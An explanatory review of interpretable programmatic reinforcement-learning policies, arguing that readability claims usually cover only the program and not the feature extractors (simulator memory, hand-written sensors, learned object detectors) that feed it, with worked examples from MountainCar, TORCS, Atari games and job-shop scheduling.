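# Programmatic policies with engineered or learned inputs: what stays opaque

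## Programs that act on features instead of raw observations

Programmatic policies are rules for choosing actions, written as a short program, a decision tree, a set of if-then rules or a compact formula so that a person can read them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, develop them as an alternative to neural networks, whose thousands or millions of numerical weights nobody can follow by reading. Most of these programs read a few named values, such as the speed of a car or the height of a ball, rather than raw images from a camera or game screen. Something else has to produce those values, so how well a person can understand the whole system depends on both the program and whatever produces its inputs.

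### Policies, rewards and a readable example

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number the task designer chooses to reflect how desirable an outcome is. A policy is a function that picks the next action based on what the agent has observed so far. The value of a policy π is its expected sum of discounted rewards, R(π) = E[Σ γ^i R_i], where R_i is the reward at step i and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest R(π). In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and for video games its observation is usually a stack of recent screen images.

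Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a complete policy for MountainCar, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The program receives two numbers, s[0] and s[1], and computes one score for each of its three actions. To get a score it multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the two products to a constant:

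| Action | Constant | Weight on s[0] | Weight on s[1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the car left | 0.575 | 0.969 | −30.830 |
| Leave it alone | −0.63 | −0.205 | 22.592 |
| Push the car right | 0.054 | −0.763 | 8.237 |

The program then takes the action with the highest score. When the car is near the bottom of the valley (s[0] = −0.5) and rolling left (s[1] = −0.02), the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the program pushes left. With the velocity reversed, they are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. At this spot, the policy pushes the way the car is already rolling, which builds up the car's swing. A reader can check this with a calculator, but needs the simulator's documentation to know that s[0] is the car's position and s[1] its velocity.

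### Distilling a program from a neural network

Good programs are hard to find directly because a small edit can change a program's reward in irregular ways. The usual remedy is distillation, which means training a readable policy to copy the actions of a neural one. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that later work often returns to. A person first writes a sketch, a grammar that fixes the programs' general shape but leaves conditions and constants open. The algorithm, Neurally Directed Program Search, then trains a neural network by deep reinforcement learning and uses it as an oracle, a reference that supplies an action for any input. It generates a pool of simple programs that imitate the oracle and keeps the one that earns the most reward. It then works in rounds, building variants of the current program, tuning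 their constants, and keeping the variant whose outputs are closest to the oracle's. Closeness is measured by the sum of ‖e(h) − e_N(h)‖ over a set of recorded histories h, where e is the program and e_N the network. The search stops when the reward no longer improves.

The choice of histories matters because an imperfect program drifts into situations the network never encountered. For instance, it may steer a car into a wall that the network always avoided, and a record of the network's driving doesn't show what to do then. The algorithm therefore runs the current program at intervals, collects the situations that arise, and labels them with the actions the network would take. Without this step, the search produced no program that could complete a lap in the driving simulator.

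Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, distilled networks into decision trees with a method called VIPER. It draws training examples in proportion to the difference between the value of a situation and the value of the worst action available in it, so the tree can use its branches on the situations where a mistake matters most. They reported trees ten times smaller than the unweighted procedure gave. That advantage may not be general. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that on the original Atari version of Pong, trees of equal size scored about the same with and without the weighting. They suggest this may be due to their different kind of tree, their different way of limiting its size, or the quality of the network's value estimates.

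Programs can also be produced by methods other than distillation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes PROPEL, a 2019 method that alternates between improving a neural policy and projecting it back into the space of programs. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to synthesise programs from rewards. With distillation, at least, the finished program replaces the network, so a reader who studies the program sees the rule that selects the actions. For this reason, Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, class the 2018 framework as intrinsically interpretable. They contrast it with post-hoc methods, which analyse a model after training, often by building a second, simpler model to explain it.

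### The program and its front end

Write x for the raw observation, P for the program, and g for the front end, meaning whatever turns the raw observation into the named values (the features) that the program reads. The whole system is then

action = P(g(x)).

The front end may be hand-written code or a neural network. It may also do nothing, as in MountainCar, where the simulator provides position and velocity directly. Some systems have more stages. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes agents called SCoBots, in which one stage extracts objects from the frames, another computes relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds, and a decision tree picks the action. The object extractor clearly belongs to g, and the tree is P. The stage between them is a fixed list of readable functions, so one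 could count it as part of either, and the choice makes no difference to how the system behaves.

The 2018 framework of Verma and colleagues hardly covers the front end that produces a program's inputs. The formalism allows for one, since it defines a policy as a function of observations and doesn't restrict what an observation may be. The driving simulator in their experiments could have supplied a rendered camera view, but they used 29 sensor readings, each with a name and a known meaning. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the experiments "only considered environments with symbolic inputs", and they name perceptual inputs as a natural next step that might bring new algorithmic difficulties. Puiutta and Veith repeated the caveat two years later.

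Claims that such systems are interpretable mostly concern P alone. Verma and colleagues call their policies compact and human-readable "by construction", and add that interpretability is qualitative and hard to demonstrate by experiment. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes programs from this family as "intuitively" more interpretable than its neural policies, because one can choose a language that people find easy to read. *DiPRL* (2026), a method for learning programs by reinforcement learning, leaves it to future studies to determine whether its programs help human readers.

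In 2025, Kohler and colleagues tried to measure how hard policies are to understand without using human subjects. They rewrote roughly 40,000 policies of different kinds as plain sequential Python code. They recorded the size of the code in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it, and the time it needs to produce one action, as a proxy for the effort of working through a single decision. These are sensible proxies for code, and the results agreed with earlier user studies on several points. But both proxies cover only the program text. For the Atari games in the set, Kohler and colleagues replaced the screen images with ready-made lists of objects, so neither proxy includes the work of getting from pixels to objects.

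Assessing only the program's readability fits poorly with how the field defines interpretability. Puiutta and Veith tie interpretability to a person's ability to understand a model's decisions and ultimately to predict its behaviour, a definition that *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* adopts. When a system works from images, its behaviour is the mapping from the image x to the action. A reader who understands the program P can predict the action from the features, but needs some grasp of the feature extractor g to predict it from the image. The system's residual opacity is the part of its behaviour that remains unexplained once a reader fully understands the program. One recent framework for scheduling programs, *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), does discuss the readability of the front end alongside that of the program. It treats the front end as a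 separate "perception part", which abstracts the raw state into human-understandable concepts and passes them through linear models.

### What a reader may want to know

The word "interpretable" covers several questions that Pong, the electronic table-tennis game, helps to separate. In the Atari 2600 version, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left one. Each frame has 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 100,800 numbers. Suppose a front end reduces the frame to two features, ball_y and paddle_y, which are the vertical positions of the ball and the agent's paddle, measured from the top of the screen. The program then moves the paddle up if ball_y is smaller than paddle_y and down otherwise.

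Reading P is enough to tell what it computes for every possible pair of values, but larger programs are harder to understand because of their size. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that no type of model is inherently readable, since a deep enough decision tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. VIPER's largest tree had just under a thousand nodes. Kohler and colleagues, whose own programs have at most 64 nodes, count VIPER's trees among the policies with too many rules to be called interpretable.

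A reader may also want to know what each input means. If g is a few lines of code that look for pixels of the ball's colour, the reader can check that the name ball_y fits the number g computes. If g is a neural network, the name describes only what the network was meant to learn to output, and the number may differ from the ball's true position in ways the reader can't find by reading P. Lipton similarly argued that a transparent model's inputs must themselves be understandable, which rules out some models with "highly engineered or anonymous features". He was writing about ordinary prediction, where an input might be a patient's blood pressure.

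P only partly shows which parts of x determine the action. The image affects the action only through ball_y and paddle_y, so any two frames that yield the same values for both get the same action. But P doesn't show which of the 100,800 numbers in the frame affect those two values. A neural front end might estimate the ball's height partly from the position of the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball in Pong. Delfosse and colleagues found that networks trained on Pong's pixels can come to depend on that paddle.

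Importance maps mark the pixels to which a network's output is most sensitive. As Kohler and colleagues point out, they show which inputs affect a decision but leave unclear how the decision uses them. A readable program shows how a decision uses its features, but not how those features are computed from pixels. The two could be combined, although a map drawn for a neural front end would still show only which pixels its output is sensitive to.

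### OCAtari and ground-truth objects

Much of the work on readable policies for Atari games avoids the front end by reading objects from the simulator. The standard tool is OCAtari (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), which is built on the Arcade Learning Environment, the usual collection of Atari games for research. At every step, OCAtari lists the objects in the game with their category, position, width, height and colour. Pong has five objects: the agent's paddle, the enemy's paddle, the ball and the two scores.

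OCAtari can fill its list of objects in two ways. The vision method filters the image by colour and uses simple rules about where objects can be. In Pong, for example, the enemy's paddle and the scores share a colour, so the method tells them apart by their place on the screen. The memory method reads the 128 bytes of the emulated console's working memory. To find out what each byte encodes, Delfosse and colleagues had human players, random agents and trained agents play while the vision method tracked the objects, and looked for correlations between object positions and bytes. They also altered single bytes and watched what changed on the screen. Some games needed further decoding, since a position may exist in memory only as an anchor point plus an offset. The memory method is on average 50 times faster than the vision method, which makes it attractive for training. In this literature,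 "ground-truth objects" are positions and properties taken from the simulator's memory in this way, not inferred from pixels.

To test the memory method, Delfosse and colleagues compared its object list with the vision method's over 500 frames, counting a detection as correct if the two methods placed the object within five pixels of each other. In Pong, with a trained agent playing, the methods always agreed on the agent's own paddle. The memory method also found every ball that the vision method found, but about a quarter of its ball entries had no counterpart on the screen (a precision of 76.0%). This is probably because the display of many Atari games freezes for a few frames after certain events and omits objects that remain in memory. Delfosse and colleagues consider this harmless for play, since the agent's actions have no effect in those frames, but a program can still receive a ball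 position when no ball is visible.

The list also omits static parts of the scene, such as the walls in Pong, because they do not count as objects. An agent can learn where Pong's walls are from the way the game behaves, but in Ms. Pac-Man the whole maze is missing, and a program cannot test for walls that are not among its inputs.

The first published programs for Pong already took features as input. VIPER's tree read a symbolic state, and Bastani and colleagues argued in a footnote that this restriction is reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most proofs about a controller need a symbolic model of the environment anyway. That is a fair point about proofs, but it offers little help when a system has to start from camera images. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) concluded more generally that tree policies have limited practical use without a method for extracting interpretable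 relations from the domain. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues still took their Atari states from OCAtari's memory method, both to save computation and because object detection was "not the core focus" of the work. With at most 64 nodes, their programs matched or beat the original neural policies on six of eight games and came close on the other two. To do this, the programs had to compare features, for instance by subtracting one object's position from another's. Trees that tested one feature at a time performed much worse. The SCoBots experiments also assumed a working object extractor and took their object lists from OCAtari.

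In such experiments the program's inputs come from the console's memory, so the pixels have no influence on the action. The scores therefore measure how well a short program can play when its inputs are nearly perfect, and don't measure the errors that a learned front end would add. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) still listed the use of interpretable state representations among the field's open questions. Later that year, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) put a learned object extractor, trained without labels, in front of SCoBots' readable rules, so that the agent worked from the screen again.

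## Hand-crafted features as program inputs

A program's inputs can leave much opaque to its reader even when no neural network produces them. The driving experiments of Verma and colleagues are a useful example because they used named sensor readings throughout, and one of the resulting programs is short enough to work through by hand.

### The TORCS acceleration program

TORCS, The Open Racing Car Simulator, offers a driving program up to 89 sensor readings and, optionally, a rendered view of the track. Verma and colleagues chose 29 of the readings and asked for two outputs, steering and acceleration. Their search then found an acceleration program that uses only two of the 29: TrackPos, the car's position relative to the centre line of the track, and RPM, the speed of the engine. Written as a formula, the program is

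acceleration = 3.97 · (T − RPM) + 0.01 · S + 48.79 · (previous RPM − RPM)

where S is the sum of T − RPM over the last five readings. The target T is 0.44 when TrackPos lies between −0.001 and 0.001, and 0.40 otherwise. Engineers call this a PID controller. Its three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated recent error and the rate of change.

Suppose the car is off the centre line and RPM holds steady at 0.35. The first term is 3.97 × 0.05, or about 0.20, the second is 0.0025 and the third is zero, so the program accelerates gently. If RPM has just risen from 0.34 to 0.35, the third term becomes −0.49 and outweighs the others, so the program eases off although the engine is still below its target.

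Verma and colleagues timed the programs in three-lap races against the neural policy that had guided the search. They also ran a search that allowed no conditions, so that the program could not switch between targets. Average lap times, in minutes and seconds, were:

| Track | Neural policy | Program | Program without conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 0:54.27 | 1:01.56 | 1:01.60 |
| Aalborg | 1:49.66 | 2:38.87 | 2:45.13 |

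The program takes 13% longer than the network on the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, and 45% longer on the harder one, Aalborg. The constants above come from the search on Aalborg. The search on CG-Speedway-1 found a program of the same shape with different constants, including RPM targets of 0.64 and 0.60. On both tracks, a separate steering program reads only TrackPos.

The programs did better than the network on tracks not used in training. Programs trained on CG-Speedway-1 finished races on two similar tracks, whereas the network crashed after 1,608 metres on one and 1,902 metres on the other. TrackPos may help because it has the same meaning on every track. But the network also received TrackPos, so the choice of features can't be the whole explanation. The programs' restricted form probably matters too.

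### What the reader takes on trust

The formula does not define TrackPos. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2018), which uses the same simulator, describes it as the distance between the car and the track axis, scaled by the track's width. It is 0 on the axis, and values beyond 1 or −1 mean that the car has left the track. On a track 10 metres wide, a TrackPos of 0.001 is therefore 5 millimetres from the axis. A reader without this definition would probably take the condition to mean "near the middle of the track", but it holds only when the car is almost exactly on the axis. The condition may contribute little on CG-Speedway-1, where removing it slowed the lap by 0.04 seconds. Verma and colleagues treat differences under a second as noise from the starting position.

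RPM raises a similar problem. *Reinforcement Learning and Deep Learning based Lateral Control for Autonomous Driving* (2018) gives the engine speed range in its version of TORCS as 0 to 10,000 revolutions per minute, yet the program compares RPM with 0.40, so the reading has been rescaled by a factor that Verma and colleagues don't state. If the factor is 10,000, the two targets are 4,400 and 4,000 revolutions per minute, but with another factor the same program would describe a different way of driving.

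The third term also depends on the time between two readings. *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013) documents competition software for TORCS that sends the readings about every 20 milliseconds of simulated time. If the readings came one-tenth as often, a steady rise in engine speed would produce a third term ten times as large. The weight of 48.79 suits one interval, which does not appear in the program.

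In a simulator, these values come from code that has complete access to the simulated world. TORCS's *Robot Track Tools API* includes functions that return the width of the track at a given point and convert a car's global coordinates into a position relative to the track. Any code that computes TrackPos needs a map of the track to get this kind of information. Loiacono and colleagues explain that the competition gave driving programs a fixed list of sensors because, in the original simulator, every program could inspect all the internal data, so two programs might use different information and could not be compared fairly. Their manual says that the sensors for opponents measure distance "as the crow flies", even where the straight line crosses the edge of the track. A program that brakes for a nearby opponent might therefore brake for a car on the other side of a hairpin bend.

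A reader can settle all of these points by finding the right manual or source file, an advantage over a neural front end, which has no such file. But understanding the system then includes reading the feature code, and the program's length doesn't reflect that work.

### Moving work from the program to its features

The boundary between program and front end is a design choice, and moving it can make a program look simpler without simplifying the system. For example, the Pong rule from earlier moves the paddle up when the ball is above it. A standard decision tree, as *MAVIPER* (2022) describes it, compares one feature with a cutoff at each branch. On a plot of ball_y against paddle_y, each comparison draws a horizontal or vertical line, but the boundary between "up" and "down" is diagonal, so the tree has to approximate it with a staircase.

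Suppose ball_y and paddle_y both range from 0 to 160 pixels, and a tree that receives only these positions must choose correctly whenever they differ by at least 10 pixels. Each "up" or "down" region can follow the diagonal for at most 20 pixels before it includes a point where the other answer is right. The tree therefore needs at least eight regions of each kind, which takes at least 15 comparisons. Halving the tolerance to 5 pixels raises the minimum to 31. A tree that receives the difference ball_y − paddle_y as a feature needs one comparison and makes no errors.

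This trade is a good one because anyone can understand a subtraction. But computations that nobody can understand can be moved into the front end in the same way. For example, any policy π, however opaque, can serve as the front end g to a one-line program P that returns its input unchanged, so that P(g(x)) = π(x) for every observation x. No one would publish such a system as interpretable, but it shows that the length of P is informative only if we also know what g does.

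Delfosse and colleagues trained their SCoBots agents on nine Atari games with and without relational concepts, which are values computed from two or more objects or frames. Removing these concepts lowered the decision trees' scores in six games but significantly affected the neural policies only in Seaquest. They explain that a network, unlike a tree, can recompute a distance within its layers. The trees' good scores therefore depend partly on calculations that somebody put into the front end. A network can do without those, but it then does the calculation in weights that no one can read.

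SCoBots uses a hand-written list of relations, including distances along each axis, speed, velocity and the name of an object's colour. Applying a single distance function to every pair among ten objects yields 45 values, most of them useless for any given game. A person therefore prunes the list before training by removing objects, properties, functions or particular pairs. For Pong, Delfosse and colleagues removed the scores, the colours and the opponent's paddle, among other things. The finished tree does not show what they removed, even though the removals shaped it. Without the opponent's paddle among its inputs, the agent could no longer place its own paddle by following the opponent's.

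Feature lists in other work reflect similar choices. Bastani and colleagues extracted the inputs to their Pong tree from raw images. The inputs were the ball's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). They describe the inputs as seven-dimensional but list eight, so the exact number is unclear. The list doesn't include the difference between the ball's position and the paddle's. The tree had 769 nodes and reached the maximum score of 21. The staircase effect may account for some of its size, but Bastani and colleagues didn't test this, and their aim was a tree that a computer could verify.

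If the front end estimates jerk from a video game by taking differences between successive frames, it needs four positions, p₁ to p₄, and computes p₄ − 3p₃ + 3p₂ − p₁. When rounding puts each position off by up to half a pixel, the result can be off by up to 4 pixels, which might exceed the true value. A branch in the tree that tests jerk may therefore respond largely to rounding error, and a reader could find this out only from the extraction code.

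Programs for Karel, a simulated grid robot invented for teaching programming, read true-or-false tests instead of numbers, such as whether the square ahead is clear or whether a marker lies on the robot's square. Each test has an exact meaning because the grid world's designers wrote it. The tests still save the program some work, since a program given only a map, a position and a heading would need a separate case for each of the four directions to find out whether the square ahead is clear.

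### Scheduling with five concepts

*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) shows how far a careful designer can take this approach. Its framework, ProRL, learns programs for job shop scheduling, in which a factory has to process a set of jobs, each consisting of operations on particular machines, and finish the last one as early as possible. The raw state contains the duration and status of every operation. ProRL replaces it with five concepts, each computed by a short piece of code, and the learned program combines them in weighted sums. One of the published programs has two conditions:

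| Concept | How ProRL computes it | Weight in condition 1 | Weight in condition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine load balance (LD) | gap between the largest and smallest machine load, divided by the largest | 0.79 | −0.24 |
| Available machine ratio (AM) | free machines divided by all machines | −0.84 | 1.66 |
| Available operation ratio (AO) | available operations divided by all operations | 1.20 | 1.35 |
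| Job remaining time balance (JD) | gap between the most and least work left in a job, divided by the most | −0.84 | −1.98 |
| Shortest operation remaining time balance (ST) | gap between the longest and shortest remaining operation, divided by the longest | −1.84 | 1.46 |
| Constant | | 1.00 | −1.11 |

If the first sum is positive, the program picks the job with the most work remaining. If only the second is positive, it picks the job with the fewest operations left. If neither is, it picks the job whose next operation is shortest. When all five concepts equal 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, so the program picks the job with the most work remaining. Raising ST to 0.8 changes the first sum to −0.317 and the second to 0.453, so the program switches to the job with the fewest operations left.

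The three concepts with "balance" in their names measure imbalance. Each is 0 when the quantities are perfectly even and approaches 1 as they grow apart. A reader who goes by the names alone will get the direction of their effect backwards. *Scheduling That Speaks* interprets its own program correctly, taking a low ST to mean that operation times vary little. The weights are visible, but reading them correctly depends on the formulas, which are in an appendix.

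The concepts also discard information. An AM of 0.5 means that half the machines are free, but doesn't identify which ones, and any two situations with the same five values lead to the same choice of rule. The program selects a dispatching rule, which recovers some of the lost detail by using the actual durations to choose a job. These rules are a few words long and factories have used them for decades, so they add little opacity. Still, a complete account of the system has to cover the concepts and the rules as well as the program.

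The results are strong for such a small program. On standard problems with 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules were on average 1.02% longer than the best known, compared with 7.06% for a neural network that chose among the same dispatching rules. On a set with 20 jobs and 15 machines, the figures were 13.40% for ProRL and 23.25% for the neural network, compared with 1.80% for a conventional solver given an hour per problem. ProRL trains a new program for every problem instance, so the weights in the table above fit one set of jobs and aren't general advice on scheduling. The five concepts came from earlier scheduling research, and *Scheduling That Speaks* leaves the automatic discovery of concepts to future work.

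### Whether measures of interpretability count features

Kohler and colleagues' size and time measures cover only the program text, so they depend on which computations the designer puts in the front end. If the front end for Pong supplies ball_y − paddle_y, the program no longer needs a subtraction or a staircase of threshold tests, and both measures improve. A person who wants to predict the paddle's movement from the screen still has just as much to understand.

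Kohler and colleagues found that the number of features matters. In their statistical model, which predicted the two measures from properties of each task, the number of input values accounted for about 81% of the predictive importance for the time measure and 36% for the size measure. Pong has 20 input values in their setup and Seaquest has 180, and none of their simple policies solved Seaquest. But these results concern only the number of features, and an input called s[0] counts the same in both measures whether it holds a position visible on the screen or the output of a large network.

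One extension would be to rewrite the feature code as plain Python, as Kohler and colleagues already do with the policies, and measure the two together. This would add a few lines for the distances and speeds in SCoBots. For a neural object extractor it would add so much that the size of the policy would hardly affect the total, which may be a fair description of such systems.

Other proxies also overlook the features themselves. Counting the nodes of a tree leaves them out by definition. Bastani and colleagues compared trees with networks by the time a computer needs to verify them, but the properties being verified are usually stated in terms of the features. Kohler and colleagues also mention a 2024 proposal by Bashir, Bowling and Lelis to score a program based on a language model's explanation of it. *Scheduling That Speaks* had ChatGPT-4.1 explain one of its programs and suggested checking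 that such explanations mention only concepts in the program and give each weight the right sign. An explanation could pass this check and still mislead a factory manager by describing a program that responds to unbalanced machines as responding to well-balanced ones.

User studies would be the natural way to find out how much features matter to human readers. Kohler and colleagues cite studies from 2010 and 2011 by Freitas, Martens, Verbeke and their co-authors, in which participants found decision trees easier to understand than models built on equations, such as linear models and oblique trees, whose branches test weighted sums of several features. An older study found that people also rate models of the same type differently depending on their size. None of these findings concerns what the features mean or how hard they are to compute.

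Whether a tree is oblique or ordinary can depend on where its features are computed. A branch that tests ball_y − paddle_y < 0 belongs to an oblique tree if the program does the subtraction, and to an ordinary tree if the front end does it. The same system can therefore fall into the class that people found harder or the class they found easier. ProRL's conditions are weighted sums of five concepts, which places its programs with the oblique trees, although *Scheduling That Speaks* describes linear models as interpretable and acknowledges that studies with human subjects would be a valuable next step. A useful study would give all participants the same program but present its features differently, with some seeing s[0], others a name, and others a name with its formula. All participants would then predict the action from the raw observation.

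### Physical sensors

Defenders of feature-based programs can argue that many inputs need no explanation because they are physical measurements. A tachometer measures engine speed whatever the task, its manufacturer can specify its accuracy, and a mechanic can test it against a second instrument. This is a good argument for inputs such as the position and velocity of the car in MountainCar. It also explains why the TORCS program feels more transparent than a program that reads a network's output, at least for RPM, once someone supplies the scale.

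The reply covers fewer cases than it seems to, because people apply the word "sensor" to values that no instrument measures. *Reinforcement Learning and Deep Learning based Lateral Control for Autonomous Driving* divides its simulator's inputs into the camera and the "physical sensors", which include a range meter and an angle sensor whose readings the simulator calculates. *AutoDRIVE Simulator* (2022), a technical report on a simulator for small autonomous vehicles, first says that the steering sensor measures the steering angle, then says that it records the latest command sent to the steering actuator. The throttle sensor works the same way.

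While the steering responds immediately, the last steering command matches the wheels' actual angle, so reading one instead of the other does no harm. If the steering jams, a program that reads this sensor receives its own last command as though the wheels had turned, so it cannot detect the fault. Someone who checks the program line by line will not find the problem either, since the rule may be sensible for a sensor that measures the wheels. Moving the program to a car with a real steering sensor changes what the input means, even though the code stays the same.

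TrackPos is a harder case, because a car has no instrument that measures its distance from the middle of the road. The TORCS simulator can calculate it from the map. A real car would have to estimate it, either by locating itself precisely on a stored map or by finding the edges of the lane in camera images. Finding the lane edges usually relies on a trained neural network. The acceleration program would look the same in the simulated car and the real one, but if the real car used such a network, the program's first line would depend on the network's output.

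## Object detectors trained separately from the policy

In many systems that connect a readable program to a camera or a game screen, designers first train an object detector, then hold it fixed and learn a program that acts on the objects it detects. Similarly, a lane-finding network for a real car would normally be trained on road images before anyone wrote a driving program to use its output. Other systems keep adjusting the detector with the reward signal, but separate training lets designers build and measure each part by itself.

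### The three stages of SCoBots

SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, divide a policy into the three stages outlined earlier:

frames → objects → relations → action

The object extractor takes the most recent frames and returns a list of objects. Each entry gives the object's category, position, size and colour, as in OCAtari, plus its orientation and previous position. The relation extractor applies a fixed set of functions to this list and returns a vector of numbers in which each element always represents the same relation. The action selector uses this vector to choose an action.

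Only the object extractor and the action selector have learned components, and Delfosse and colleagues train them separately because this makes each learning problem simpler. They first use reinforcement learning to train the action selector as a neural network with two layers of 64 units, then distil it into a decision tree with VIPER. In one frame of the game Skiing, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Anyone who trusts the object list can check this decision against the screen.

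The formal definition of SCoBots requires each object's identifier to appear at most once in the list. Ground-truth objects meet this condition automatically because the simulator supplies their identities, but a front end that starts from pixels must infer them. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Nils Grandien, Quentin Delfosse and Kristian Kersting built such a front end and named the resulting system DINSA.

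### Finding objects without labels

DINSA finds objects with SPACE, a kind of autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. SPACE encodes the background separately and divides the foreground into a grid of cells. For each cell, the code holds a number indicating whether an object is present, a box marking where it is, and a learned vector describing what it looks like. DINSA keeps the box and vector of each cell whose presence number passes a cutoff.

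A network trained to reconstruct images is barely penalized for missing a small object such as a ball, which covers only a few pixels. DINSA therefore trains SPACE with two extra loss terms, together called MOC (motion and object continuity). The motion term steers the boxes towards whatever moves against the background. The continuity term makes the vectors of the same object in successive frames more similar and the vectors of different objects less similar. The training images came from an agent that pressed buttons at random, so they would lack any object that appears only after skilled play, a limitation Grandien and colleagues acknowledge.

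A reader can check the boxes by drawing them on the frame, but cannot check the appearance vectors this way because their entries have no names. The reader also cannot tell from the system why one cell passed the cutoff and another did not.

Two further steps at this stage are easy to read but do not appear in the final rules. A hand-written filter discards boxes where moving objects cannot appear. In Boxing, for example, it keeps only boxes between about 15% and 86% of the image's height, which removes the score and the clock. DINSA also passes on only the centres of the boxes, so the object list omits height, width, colour and orientation. Rules learned from these inputs therefore cannot include orientation, which matters in Skiing.

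### Naming the objects

DINSA next groups the unnamed objects by their appearance vectors, using k-means, a standard algorithm that places k centres among the data points and assigns each point to the nearest centre. Here k is the number of object types that OCAtari lists for the game. The algorithm only numbers the groups, so Grandien and colleagues labelled a small set of example objects with names from the simulator and gave each centre the most common name among its 24 nearest examples. During play, each object receives the name of its nearest centre. Grandien and colleagues concede that the labelling departs from the otherwise unsupervised design.

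In the finished system, the word "ball" means that an object's vector is closer to one particular centre than to any other. This definition is exact, but nobody can interpret the learned numbers it relies on, so the only practical way to test whether the name fits is to check it against many labelled frames.

Grandien and colleagues made that comparison for three games. The extractor did best in Boxing and slightly worse in Pong, where it often missed the ball. In Skiing it found and named only about four in five objects correctly, and it labelled many trees as the player. They did not train a policy for Skiing, whose reward arrives too late in the game for ordinary methods to learn from, but the rule from the SCoBots tree shows what such a label would do. Suppose the left flag is at horizontal position 100 and the skier at 95. The distance is 5, and the rule does not steer right. If the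 extractor labels a tree at position 40 as the player, the distance becomes 60 and the rule steers right, even though the rule and the subtraction are both correct.

### Tracks, slots and zeros

Calculating an object's speed requires its position in at least two frames, so DINSA has to match objects between frames. Its tracker is ordinary code that matches each known object to the closest new detection, opens a new track for any detection left over and drops any track without a match. When objects cross or overlap, the closest detection may belong to the wrong object. Grandien and colleagues expect one frame of wrong features when two objects cross, and more serious problems when they overlap for several frames. The ground-truth version didn't have this problem because OCAtari supplied each object's identity along with its position.

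The relation extractor also needs a fixed number of objects. A person decides in advance how many of each type to allow, and DINSA fills these slots in order of distance from the player, discarding any surplus. The feature Flag1 therefore refers to whichever flag is closest at the moment, and its value can jump when the skier passes one flag and another takes its place. If the extractor has mislabeled a tree as the player, the order may be wrong.

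When a slot is empty, every relation that involves it is set to zero. In Pong, a vertical distance of zero between ball and paddle can therefore mean either that they are level or that the extractor missed the ball, and a rule based on that distance cannot distinguish the two cases. A speed of zero can likewise mean that the ball is stationary or missing. This convention is visible in the relation extractor's code but not in the rules.

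### Extracting rules

The last stage produces a program that is not very readable. After training a neural network on the relations, Grandien and colleagues let it play, taking a random action a quarter of the time, and recorded 50,000 situations. A method called ECLAIRE then turned the network into rules that compare features with cutoffs and recommend an action, for instance "if feature 3 is above 0.2 and feature 7 is at most 0.5, move up". Several rules may apply to the same situation and recommend different actions. DINSA then follows the one with the highest confidence, so a reader has to check the whole set before concluding that any one rule determines the action. Grandien and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the large number of rules and their long conditions.

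Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, observe that trees extracted from networks, too, often remain too large for people to understand reliably. They simplify a tree one edit at a time, rerun the policy after each edit, and keep the edit only if a statistical test finds the performance no worse. This pruning could shorten DINSA's last stage, but it would not help with the appearance vectors, which are opaque before any rules are applied.

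### Scores and accumulated errors

Grandien and colleagues tested four settings in each game, with one or two layers in the network and with the full list of relations or a shorter one that a person had pruned. In Pong, where the maximum score is 21, the best rule set earned 14.4 with learned objects and 15.0 with ground-truth objects. In Boxing, where the maximum is 100, the best rule sets earned 51.8 and 91.2. In both games, the same setting was best for both kinds of input, which makes it possible to see where the points went:

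| Action selector and inputs | Pong (two layers, pruned relations) | Boxing (two layers, all relations) |
|---|---|---|
| Network, ground-truth objects | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Network, learned objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, ground-truth objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules, learned objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |

In Boxing, replacing ground-truth objects with those from the learned extractor lowered the network's score by 28 points. Converting the network into rules lowered the score by 1.8 points with ground-truth objects and 13.2 with learned ones, so the two changes together lowered it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Rules with hard cutoffs may react more strongly than a network to slightly wrong inputs, but the Pong results don't support this explanation, since extracting rules there lowered the score less with learned objects (2.4 points) than with ground truth (4.0). The interaction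 in Boxing could be chance, because each figure is an average over five episodes from a single training run, and the standard deviations across episodes in Boxing ranged from about 4 to 11 points. The 28-point loss is harder to attribute to chance. Grandien and colleagues concluded that the extractor was too inaccurate for competitive play in Boxing, and that a modular design can accumulate errors.

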